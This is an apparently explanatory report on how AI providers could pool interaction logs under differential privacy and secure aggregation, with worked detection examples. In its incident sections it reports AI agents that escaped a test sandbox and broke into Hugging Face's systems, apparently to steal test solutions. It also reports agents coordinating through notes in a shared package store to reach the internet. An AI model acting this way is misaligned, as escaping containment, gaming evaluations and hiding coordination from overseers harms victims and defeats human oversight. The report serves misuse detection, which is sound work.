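# Privacy-preserving techniques for pooling AI interaction logs across organisations

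## Patterns that no single AI provider can see

Pooling AI interaction logs means using the logs of several AI providers together to answer a question. Any such arrangement is a pool, even if the logs never move. A provider is an organisation that runs AI models for others and keeps records of their use. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but companies that host models built by other developers also count. An interaction log records the prompts, outputs, tool calls, times and account for each use of a model.

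People and software agents move between AI providers, but a provider that searches its own logs can find only the part of a pattern that passed through its own models. Pooling logs could reveal more of the pattern, but the logs hold private conversations and commercial secrets. Several techniques could give a joint answer while exposing less of both. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that no one person's data changes them by much. Secure aggregation reveals the sum of several parties' numbers but not the individual numbers. Federated analytics leaves the data with its holders, who send only intermediate results. Secure hardware runs an agreed program on joined data inside a sealed area of a processor. Other methods group conversations by topic or compare short codes derived from prompts. Most of the existing systems run inside one company. Running them across the logs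 of rival AI providers is still a proposal, as far as the companies have made public.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

A provider can record the input text, output text, time, session identifier and account for each call to a hosted model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who deploy them, assumes that providers keep a log of this kind for a limited period. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, so a single task may produce many log entries. The model's tool requests appear in the log as output, and whatever the agent's software sends back appears in the next input.

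The provider sees nothing beyond that boundary. It does not see what the tool did, what machine the agent runs on, or how the operator's software may have rewritten a text before the model received it. A log can therefore contain a request for a program that scans a network, and no trace of whether anyone ran the program or against whom. The owner of the scanned network has the opposite problem: plenty of traffic, and no way to read from it which provider, session or account lay behind it. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can join the two halves by hand, using platform records, financial trails and legal process. Their worry is throughput, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents may produce incidents faster than that. (Their remedy is to plant a distinctive text where the agent will read it, then have the provider search its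 log for that text.)

### Four kinds of divided pattern

The simplest pattern that a single provider can miss is one actor using accounts at several providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Each company held logs of only part of that campaign. An actor who gave the innocuous steps to one model and the rest to another could keep either log from looking alarming.

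The same attack may also recur at several providers. Distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SecurityBrief UK reports that some of the account networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own interface and outside cloud platforms, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, lists similar allegations about OpenAI's and Google's models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards,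 can likewise recur across providers.

A slow shift across many users can happen without anyone coordinating it. Suppose the share of people who ask a model to choose their medical treatment, when they used to ask it to explain the options, rises by a fraction of a percent each month. A provider that noticed this in its own log could attribute it to a new model, a price change or a different mix of customers. If four providers saw the same shift over the same months, explanations specific to one provider would be much less likely.

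Agents on different models can also affect one another. The clearest record of this comes from inside a single company. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident described below recounts how agents in its research environment began leaving notes for each other in May 2026 in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. One agent left a note asking any other agent to upload a file it lacked. Others found such notes and added their own, and by late May some agents were using what they had learned there to get onto the internet. In July, agents on two different OpenAI models were posting to a board of this kind. OpenAI held the records of every agent involved, and an internal team saw some of the activity in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what it meant. If the agents had come from two providers, each company would have held only its own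 agents' records.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two companies each held part of the evidence about one attack, and for about a day both were investigating it without knowing that their cases were connected. One was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers publish models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of its production systems by autonomous agents. The company had used a log of more than 17,000 attacker events to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials, but it did not know which model drove the agents. The model could have been one hosted by a provider, with its safeguards broken, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, running on the attacker's own machines.

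The missing half was at OpenAI. The company had been testing its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, and the agents under test had escaped their sealed environment on 8 July. They reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In a later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face interprets the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions.

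OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual calls connected with its research systems, but nothing in the alert linked them to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and reported that its investigation had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account. The matching credentials, hostname and storage account linked the two cases, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

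The case offers qualified support for pooling. The victim had an excellent log but could not name the provider, and the provider, OpenAI, took four days from the public disclosure to recognise its own agents. The case also shows that a few rare, exact strings can establish whose agents were involved once somebody compares them. But OpenAI's systems already held much of what it needed. From 8 July its agents had posted requests for Hugging Face material on their message board, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. If it had read its own log better, it might not have needed the comparison. The comparison was also easy to justify on privacy grounds, because both parties were willing and one was asking the other about specific stolen credentials during an open emergency. Routinely comparing everything in several logs would be harder to justify.

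In other cases, the two halves of the evidence have not been combined. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found agents making crude and apparently failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The behaviour matched activity that Transluce had earlier traced to OpenAI's agents, but without access to OpenAI's internal data, Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

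### Whom the data needs protection from

Other providers are the most obvious risk, since the members of a pool compete. Besides what users say, logs reveal how many customers a company has, what they use its models for and how fast each line of business grows. FDD's brief points out that American guidance from 2014 treats the sharing of cybersecurity information as unlikely to breach antitrust law, but makes an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Firms that exchanged large amounts of user data could fall within that exception.

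The pool's operator is a separate risk. It might be an industry body, a cloud company or a public agency. If it receives contributions in readable form, a single break-in or court order exposes every member's users at once.

Readers of the results see only totals, but these can still reveal a lot about individual providers and people. If four providers publish a combined total, three of them can subtract their own figures from it to learn the fourth's. Systems that summarise conversations usually set a minimum group size, because a reader who knows that someone belongs to a very small group learns something about that person from any statement about the group.

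The traditional protection is to remove names, addresses and other identifiers before sharing data. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much personal information can still be inferred afterwards. They collected complete ChatGPT histories, with consent, from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age bracket, gender and country. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to find every message in which users stated something about their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. They then asked the same model to guess each user's traits from the rest.

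They scored the guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer others. The model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, well above simple baselines. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The country score may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because place names may have stayed in the text that the model read. Zaman and Garimella describe a step that strips named entities, such as places, in their introduction, but in their methods they use it only to audit disclosures.

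The model's errors matter as much as its correct guesses. It mistook half of the women for men and misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An investigator who relied on such guesses would expose some users and misdescribe others, without being able to tell which.

Zaman and Garimella measured traits rather than re-identification, which requires matching traits and other details to a person the reader already knows something about. Rival providers are unusually well placed to do that because many people have accounts with more than one of them. A company could compare a history stripped of identifiers from another provider with the histories of its own named customers. Nobody has published a test of this between AI providers. The histories of 212 Indian participants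 who also donated their Google and YouTube records give some indication of what combining sources adds. Searches were the best source for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for age, education and voting preference.

### What companies exchange today

The main channel between the large American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as likely attackers and the technical traces they leave; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members take part. According to the Forum's *Information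 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that after a year members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not published figures for those improvements or the volume or format of what members shared. None of these three documents mentions users' interaction logs.

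By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, SecurityBrief UK reported. The contents of these indicators are not public, and it is not publicly known whether the exchange has revealed any campaign that no member had noticed on its own.

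At present, providers share collections of jailbreaks, which list attacks that somebody has already recognised. A collection helps a second provider look for what the first one found, and it works well against an attack that stands out in at least one log. It doesn't help anyone find a pattern that is too faint in each log for anyone to write an entry about it, which a pool of logs might reveal.

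Legal caution partly explains why the exchange has stayed narrow. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a US House committee that firms need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The US government proposed an AI information-sharing centre in July 2025, but it had no timetable as of February 2026, according to FDD. Standards for reporting AI incidents were still under discussion in November, and the 2015 law that shields companies when they share data on digital threats was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

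The Hugging Face incident has prompted further efforts. Days afterwards, Nvidia announced an alliance that has more than 100 member companies, including Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are absent, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reported in August that the alliance had proposed an exchange of findings about AI threats. In September, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

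### Logs that a pool would miss

Even a pool that every large provider joined would miss some activity, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, without any provider having a log. Hugging Face did this during its own investigation. The hosted models it first tried refused to analyse the attack commands, so it moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Attackers can do the same, and they have more reason to if they have more to hide.

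Some providers promise certain customers zero data retention, which means storing nothing those customers send. A provider that keeps this promise has nothing from those customers to contribute to a pool. Routing services such as OpenRouter forward each request to whichever provider is cheapest, so the provider that answers may know only the intermediary. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* describes a test by the security researcher HD Moore, who sent about two million unique decoy credentials through such services in normal-looking requests from July to November 2026. In three cases somebody used a decoy, although both the intermediaries and the providers say that they store no customer data. So some records exist despite these assurances, and their holders could hardly offer them to a pool.

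Customer logs also leave out providers' internal use, which is a less obvious gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's research environment, without the safeguards and monitoring that cover its paying customers. A pool built from customer logs would have missed the incident that companies now cite when they call for more sharing. A provider that deletes entries after some weeks also cannot later measure a shift that took two years, unless it kept running counts along the way.

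### Detection power in a four-provider example

Whether a pool is worth its risks depends on how much more it can detect than a single provider can. Detection power is the probability that a real pattern raises an alarm, at a stated false-alarm rate. The definition includes the false-alarm rate because a provider could catch every pattern by raising an alarm every week.

In an invented example, four providers each have 10 million weekly accounts. In a normal week, about 400 accounts at each provider show some activity that the providers have agreed to watch. The standard deviation is 20, as expected if the accounts act independently. A campaign then adds 40 accounts at each provider, or four in every million. Each provider raises an alert when its count reaches 460, which is 3 standard deviations above normal. Without a campaign, this happens by chance in about 0.13% of weeks, or once in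 14 years.

With the campaign under way, the expected count at one provider is 440, a rise of 2 standard deviations. To reach the detection threshold of 3, the count must land at least 1 standard deviation above its new mean by chance. If counts are normally distributed, this happens about 16% of the time, so the provider has about a 16% chance of detecting the campaign in any given week.

The four counts together normally total 1,600, and the campaign adds 160. The rise from the campaign quadruples, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 20 to 40, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The rise is therefore 4 standard deviations. The alarm threshold stays at 3, so the pool misses the campaign only if random variation lowers the total by more than 1 standard deviation, which gives a detection probability of about 84%.

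It is fairer to compare the pool with all four providers' separate alarms than with just one. The chance that at least one of the four sounds is about half, but together they also produce roughly four times as many false alarms as the pool. If the providers raise their thresholds to about 3.4 standard deviations, so that their combined false-alarm rate matches the pool's, the chance that at least one alarm sounds drops to 29%.

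| Arrangement | Chance of detecting the campaign in a week | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week |
|---|---|---|
| One provider alone | 16% | 0.13% |
| Four separate alarms | 50% | 0.54% |
| Four separate alarms at stricter thresholds | 29% | 0.13% |
| Pool of two providers | 43% | 0.13% |
| Pool of three providers | 68% | 0.13% |
| Pool of four providers | 84% | 0.13% |

Spreading the accounts across providers makes the campaign much harder to detect. If all 160 were at a single provider, they would stand 8 standard deviations above normal, and that provider would almost certainly notice them. The rows for two and three providers show the effect of missing members. If one of the four stays out, the pool's chance of detecting the campaign falls by 16 percentage points.

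Much of the pool's advantage depends on the four counts fluctuating independently, which they may not do. A news story or a school holiday can move all four in the same week, so adding them cancels less of the noise. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two providers, the standard deviation of the total is about 51 instead of 40, and detection power falls from 84% to about 56%. If the counts were perfectly correlated, the pool would do no better than a single provider. The calculation also assumes that the providers already know which activity to count and that each shares its exact figure.

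## Differential privacy and the smallest pattern it lets through

In the four-provider example, the pool detects the campaign in 84% of weeks because every provider shares its exact count, but exact counts can reveal what individual accounts did. Suppose a reader knows about every account in the total except one, and 1,599 of those known accounts showed the watched activity. If the pool publishes 1,600, the reader can tell that the remaining account showed it too. Few readers know that much, but the same subtraction works on any two published totals that cover the same accounts except for a handful, for instance because a small customer left between the two counts.

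Differential privacy adds noise that makes such subtraction unreliable but can also hide the pattern the members want to find. How much the noise hides depends mostly on where in the process it is added and whose data the guarantee covers.

### The definition

The definition compares two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data, which researchers call neighbours. Take a program M that reads a dataset, makes some random choices and publishes a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

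P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so it limits how much one person's data can make a result less likely too. The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The probabilities come only from the program's random choices, so the limit holds even if someone reading the result knows the program's code and everybody else's data.

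*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an analysis of the privacy of the 2020 US census, explains that δ is a ceiling on the chance of a result that would have been impossible without the person's data. People often misread δ as the probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε. A program that publishes the whole record of one person chosen at random from n people satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. In a pool of 40 million accounts, a δ of one in 40 million would therefore allow somebody's complete log to be published every week. Sensible values of δ are far smaller than 1/n.

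The idea comes from survey research, where people asked about something embarrassing may lie or refuse to answer. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed letting chance decide part of the answer. In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" is then only weak evidence about any one person, but the researcher knows how many random answers to expect and can correct the total for them. Each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

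The general theory came four decades later. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, considered a trusted server that holds everyone's data, computes the true answer to a question and adds noise before replying. (The name "differential privacy" does not appear in that paper, as *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) points out.)

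### How much noise a count needs

Dwork and colleagues set the amount of noise by the question's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. If each account counts once, Δ is 1. Their mechanism draws the noise r from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

density of r ∝ e^(−ε|r|/Δ)

One person can shift the true answer by at most Δ, and a shift of Δ changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε at any point, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The noise has a standard deviation of √2·Δ/ε, or about 1.4 accounts for a count of accounts at ε = 1. This is the same for a thousand accounts as for 40 million, so the method suits large populations.

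Counting conversations is harder, because one busy account could add thousands of them, and no finite amount of noise can hide an account that can add any number. Organisations therefore cap what each person may contribute. Google did this when it published statistics on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, on his blog Ted is writing things. Each user counted towards at most six measures a day, each with an ε of 0.44, for a daily total of 2.64.

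A cap discards every exchange above it. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A pool that counted at most 10 exchanges per account would have registered no more than 240,000 of the 16 million exchanges. A cap of 1,000 could have kept most of them, but every count would carry noise of 1,400 instead of 14. The right cap depends on how a campaign spreads its work, which the members would not know when choosing the cap.

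### Several questions, one budget

Privacy losses add up across releases. If one release satisfies the definition with ε₁ and δ₁ and another with ε₂ and δ₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂, even if the result of the first influenced the choice of the second. An organisation can therefore set a total and divide it among its releases, which is why people call ε a budget.

Minimum group sizes do not add up in this way, because two releases can each meet the minimum and still isolate one person when a reader compares them. Differential privacy's guarantee for the published figures also does not weaken, whatever a reader later does with them and whatever other data they bring in.

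Suppose the four providers watch ten activities instead of one and want the whole weekly release to stay within ε = 1. If one account could appear in all ten counts, each count gets an ε of 0.1. The noise on each rises to 14, and the chance of detecting the campaign falls from 84% to about 77%. With 100 activities, each count gets an ε of 0.01, the noise rises to 141, and the chance of detection drops below 1%.

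A stricter cap avoids the problem. If each account counts towards only one activity a week, its data can change only one count, so the whole list has a total ε of 1 and the noise stays at 1.4. However, an account showing five suspicious activities then appears in only one count.

Finer accounting of privacy loss also helps. Releases are unlikely to all be as revealing as their worst cases, so the true loss from many releases is usually smaller than the sum. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath worked out exactly how much privacy can degrade over repeated releases in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). If a small δ is acceptable, the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. For 100 activities, bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with a δ of one in a billion needs a standard deviation of about 55, and detection power recovers to about 26%. A year of weekly releases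 uses up the budget in a similar way.

### Why one person stays hidden

The definition limits detection directly. Suppose an investigator wants to learn from the published figure whether one particular account showed the watched activity. The investigator decides in advance which figures will count as an alarm, and these form the set S. If the account did not show the activity, the alarm sounds by mistake with probability α. The definition then caps the probability that it sounds when the account did show it:

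detection power ≤ e^ε · α + δ

*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) stated this limit for δ = 0. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the investigator catches the account at most 2.7% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. The maximum is 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. The limit applies even to an investigator who has unlimited computing power and knows every other account's data. An investigator with that knowledge can reach the limit when the pool adds Laplace noise to a count.

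The limit loosens quickly for groups. To get from a dataset without k accounts to one with them, the argument passes through k pairs of neighbours, and each pair contributes another factor of e^ε. With δ = 0 the ceiling becomes e^(kε)·α. At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it rises to 7.4% for two accounts, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five accounts it is about 99%, so the guarantee hardly constrains the investigator any more. (Laplace noise still does a little better than that. It limits detection of five accounts to 83%.)

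These numbers give the smallest pattern that could be detected in a pool. If an activity normally never occurs, the noise is the only obstacle to detecting it. At ε = 1 and the false-alarm rate of 0.13% from the four-provider example, a single account raises the alarm 0.37% of the time. Detecting the activity 84% of the time takes about seven accounts at ε = 1 and about 70 at ε = 0.1.

Most activity is more common than that, so ordinary variation in the count matters more than the noise added for privacy. In the four-provider example, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 40, so the pool would probably miss a campaign of a few dozen accounts even with exact figures.

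The few exact strings that tied OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion all came from one source, and differential privacy is designed to hide evidence that depends on a single source. If the two companies had compared their logs under a strict privacy budget, the added noise would have hidden the match, and any method that reliably revealed it would have broken the privacy guarantee. Cyffers (2025) makes the general point in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, which defends the method against its critics. An analysis meant to pick out particular people needs the very information that privacy should protect, and he argues that no other definition of privacy would avoid this conflict.

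A pool could still use noisy counts as a first stage. An alarm would alert members to unusual activity across their services, and each would then search its own log for the accounts involved. The guarantee covers only the published count, so it would not affect that search. This is an inference from how the method works, and no group of AI providers has announced such an arrangement.

### Noise on the total or on every account

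In the central model, one party computes the exact total and then adds noise once. In the four-provider example at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, while the total already has a standard deviation of 40. Variances of independent quantities add, so the overall standard deviation rises only to 40.02. Detection power stays near 84%, and even at ε = 0.1 it would be about 77%.

A plain count loses the least accuracy under differential privacy. *The Test of Tests* (2023) describes a general way to make almost any statistical test private, by splitting the data into several parts and running the ordinary test on each. A test that finds a real effect 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate may then need up to five times as much data to perform as well at ε = 1. The loss is greater still when training a model. In Cyffers's comparison of image classifiers on a standard benchmark,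 the best ordinary model reaches about 90% accuracy and the best fully private one reaches 39.2%, at the fairly loose budget of ε = 8.

The central model also requires trust. Whoever computes the total sees the exact figures, and in a pool of competitors that might be the operator. (Several providers can also add the noise jointly, so that nobody holds the exact total.)

The local model removes the need for trust by randomising every record before it leaves its holder, as Warner's respondents did. If the pool applied it to each of the 40 million accounts at ε = 1, each account's record would be true with probability e/(1+e), or 73%, and false with probability 27%. In a normal week, about 10.8 million records would show the activity, although only 1,600 accounts had engaged in it.

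The operator can subtract the false reports it expects and divide the remainder by 0.46, the difference between 73% and 27%. The resulting estimate is correct on average. But chance alone gives the number of reports a standard deviation of about 2,800, which the division increases to about 6,070 accounts. A campaign of 160 accounts moves the estimate by less than 3% of that standard deviation. The chance of detecting it is 0.15%, barely above the false-alarm rate of 0.13%.

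A campaign would have to add about 18,200 accounts, 114 times as many as in the example, to raise the estimate by 3 standard deviations. A campaign of that size would reach the threshold only half the time. To reach it 84% of the time, as in the pool with exact counts, a campaign would have to add about 24,300.

The providers could loosen the privacy budget by raising ε. Google learns new words for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with a local ε of 10 for each word. At that value the pool's noise would be about 43 accounts and its detection power about 40%, but each record would reveal a good deal about its account. In a normal week one account in 25,000 shows the activity. If an account's record reports the activity, the chance that the account really shows it rises to about one in 9,200 at ε = 1 and to 47% at ε = 10.

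Local noise makes most sense when people don't trust the company that collects their data. Apple and Google use it on phones for that reason. An AI provider has already seen its users' conversations, so randomising every account would protect those users only from the operator and the other providers. Each provider could give them much the same protection by adding noise once to its own count, which would leave the combined total with noise of 2.8 instead of 6,070.

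### Conversation, person or provider

A value of ε means little without the unit it covers. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) lists the unit, and the choice between central and local noise, among the decisions that shape a guarantee as much as ε does. AI providers pooling their logs could choose from at least four units.

The weakest option protects each conversation separately. If the pool counts conversations and adds noise of 1.4, readers learn almost nothing about any single one. But a user with 50 relevant conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 50 for all of them combined, which is effectively no protection. This option suits AI logs poorly because a person's habits reveal more than any one exchange.

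User-level privacy covers everything one user contributed, but in practice a "user" is usually an account. As Desfontaines notes, somebody with several accounts or devices may get weaker protection than the stated ε. This will be common in a pool. A person with one account at each of the four providers can change the total by 4, so noise of 1.4 protects them at ε = 4. Restoring ε = 1 for that person takes noise of 5.7, which lowers detection power only to 83%. The harder problem is that the providers can't tell how many accounts a person has without comparing their customers' identities.

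The pool's ability to detect the campaign depends on this gap. If one actor controls all 160 accounts, the actor looks like 160 users, and the guarantee for each account does not hide the group. If the unit were instead the person behind the accounts, and the pool did not limit each person to fewer than 160 accounts, differential privacy would require the pool to hide the campaign, and detection power could not exceed 0.37%.

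The largest unit of protection is a whole provider. Members may want this protection because their counts reveal how their business is doing. Suppose each provider's contribution is capped at 440, the number expected during the campaign. One provider can then change the total by up to 440, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 620. The campaign adds at most 160, about a quarter of that standard deviation, so the noise hides it.

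Raising the cap doesn't help, because the noise rises with it. With only four providers in the dataset, the limit for groups means that detection power could not exceed e^4 times the false-alarm rate, or about 7%, even if all four changed completely. Differential privacy works by hiding one member among many, so a pool this small needs another way to keep its members' counts secret, such as secure aggregation.

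| What the pool does at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of detecting the campaign in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the exact total (no privacy guarantee) | 0 | 84% |
| Adds central noise that protects one account | 1.4 | 84% |
| Adds central noise that protects a person with an account at each provider | 5.7 | 83% |
| Adds central noise that protects a whole provider | 620 | 0.2% |
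| Randomises every account's record | 6,070 | 0.15% |

All rows hold the false-alarm rate at 0.13%, and they describe a single release.

### The budgets that organisations choose

Deployed systems often use larger budgets than the theory's founders had in mind. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the US Census Bureau, quotes Dwork's 2011 suggestion that ε should be around 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 or 1.1). *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reviewed 140 sources, 42 of them on deployed systems. The median ε was 2.7 in commercial systems, 5.8 in government and non-profit systems, and 0.1 in academic research. The review found that some organisations tuned ε until the results were useful enough, some followed regulation or common practice, and some chose it arbitrarily.

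The medians hide large differences in what ε covers, as these entries from Desfontaines's list show.

| System | ε | Unit | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | user | total |
| Wikimedia, recent page views | 0.72 | user per day | total |
| Google Shopping, product page views | 1 | user per day | total |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.67 | user per six hours | each device |
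| Apple, popular emojis | 4 | user per day | each device |
| Google Gboard, new words | 10 | one word | each device |
| Apple, new words typed | 16 | user per day | each device |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | user per month and analyst | total |

LinkedIn's value of 34.9 looks the worst because it is the most that one analyst could use in a month, while each query uses only 0.15. Apple's 16 for new words resets every day. Google's 10 for Gboard corresponds to a central guarantee of 0.32 for people who see only the combined result.

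Experts disagree about whether such large values protect anyone. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines calculates that at ε = 7, an attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that something is true of a person could become more than 99% certain after seeing the output. At ε = 1, the same attacker could reach at most 23%. *Escalation of Commitment* quotes Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, calling anything much above one "not a very reassuring guarantee", and applies that judgement to the Census Bureau's ε of 39.91. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that organisations may use the label to imply a theoretical guarantee that large budgets no longer provide.

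According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a privacy budget of 1 for its first deployment of differential privacy, but the system allowed 16 a day, so within days the total was too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Defenders of large budgets reply that ε describes the worst case, and that an attacker may achieve far less. Part of the gap comes from loose accounting. When Desfontaines adopted a tighter conversion formula, several values on his list fell although the systems had not changed. The number of possible answers also matters. In Cyffers's example, a person reports a favourite emoji out of 3,790 by randomised response. At ε = 1.1 the report is false 99.92% of the time, and ε must rise to about 9.3 before it is true three times in four. With only two possible answers, the report is true three times in four at ε = 1.1.

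*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* simulated an attack on the noisy figures behind the 2020 census redistricting data. The attacker tries to learn one person's record and already knows everything else. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker succeeds 49% of the time. Some other program with the same privacy budget could have let the attacker succeed up to 70% of the time, so spreading the budget over millions of statistics did help. Still, 49% is far above the 2.7% limit that ε = 1 would guarantee. A real attacker would know much less, but how much less is a guess, and differential privacy's main attraction was that it did not depend on such guesses.

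The other defence is practical. Desfontaines argues that organisations that reject a large ε usually fall back on removing names or setting minimum group sizes, rather than keeping the data private. These methods have no finite ε, and researchers have broken them repeatedly. In an older blog post, NIST, the US standards agency, observed that no one had yet successfully attacked a deployed system with a large ε. That is some evidence of safety, though Desfontaines concedes that researchers don't fully understand why large values of ε work as well as they do.

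NIST and researchers at Harvard are trying to make choices of ε easier to compare. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), and the Harvard researchers have launched a public registry of deployments, which NIST has proposed to host. Neither is likely to establish one correct value for ε. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* reports that Dwork regards the choice as a matter of policy.

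For a single count across four large providers, the members could avoid the dispute by choosing ε = 0.1, which would reduce detection power by about 7 percentage points. Large privacy budgets become tempting when the members want to monitor many activities, publish every week or keep the exact total hidden from everyone.

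## Secure aggregation of counts from rival providers

Noise large enough to hide a whole provider would also hide the campaign. In secure aggregation, each provider instead disguises its count with random numbers that cancel when someone adds the disguised counts together. The total is exact, so the pool keeps its 84% chance of detecting the campaign, and nobody sees the four counts behind it.

Researchers designed the main secure aggregation methods for large groups, such as thousands of phones. Using these methods between rival AI providers is a proposal, and they provide less protection with only four participants.

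### Masks that cancel in the sum

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, wanted to train a phone keyboard's word predictions without seeing what any one person had typed. Their method uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit. With a limit of 10,000, adding 3,000 to 9,000 gives 2,000, and subtracting 3,000 from 2,000 gives 9,000. The limit must be higher than any total the participants could reach by reporting honestly.

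Suppose providers A, B, C and D count 431, 452, 438 and 439 accounts in one week of the campaign. None reaches its own alarm level of 460, but the total of 1,760 is above the pool's alarm level of 1,720. Before sending anything, each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 9,999, called a mask. One provider adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

| Provider | Count | Masks | Number sent |
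|---|---|---|---|
| A | 431 | + 7,215 + 3,804 + 6,518 | 7,968 |
| B | 452 | − 7,215 + 1,660 + 4,276 | 9,173 |
| C | 438 | − 3,804 − 1,660 + 8,351 | 3,325 |
| D | 439 | − 6,518 − 4,276 − 8,351 | 1,294 |
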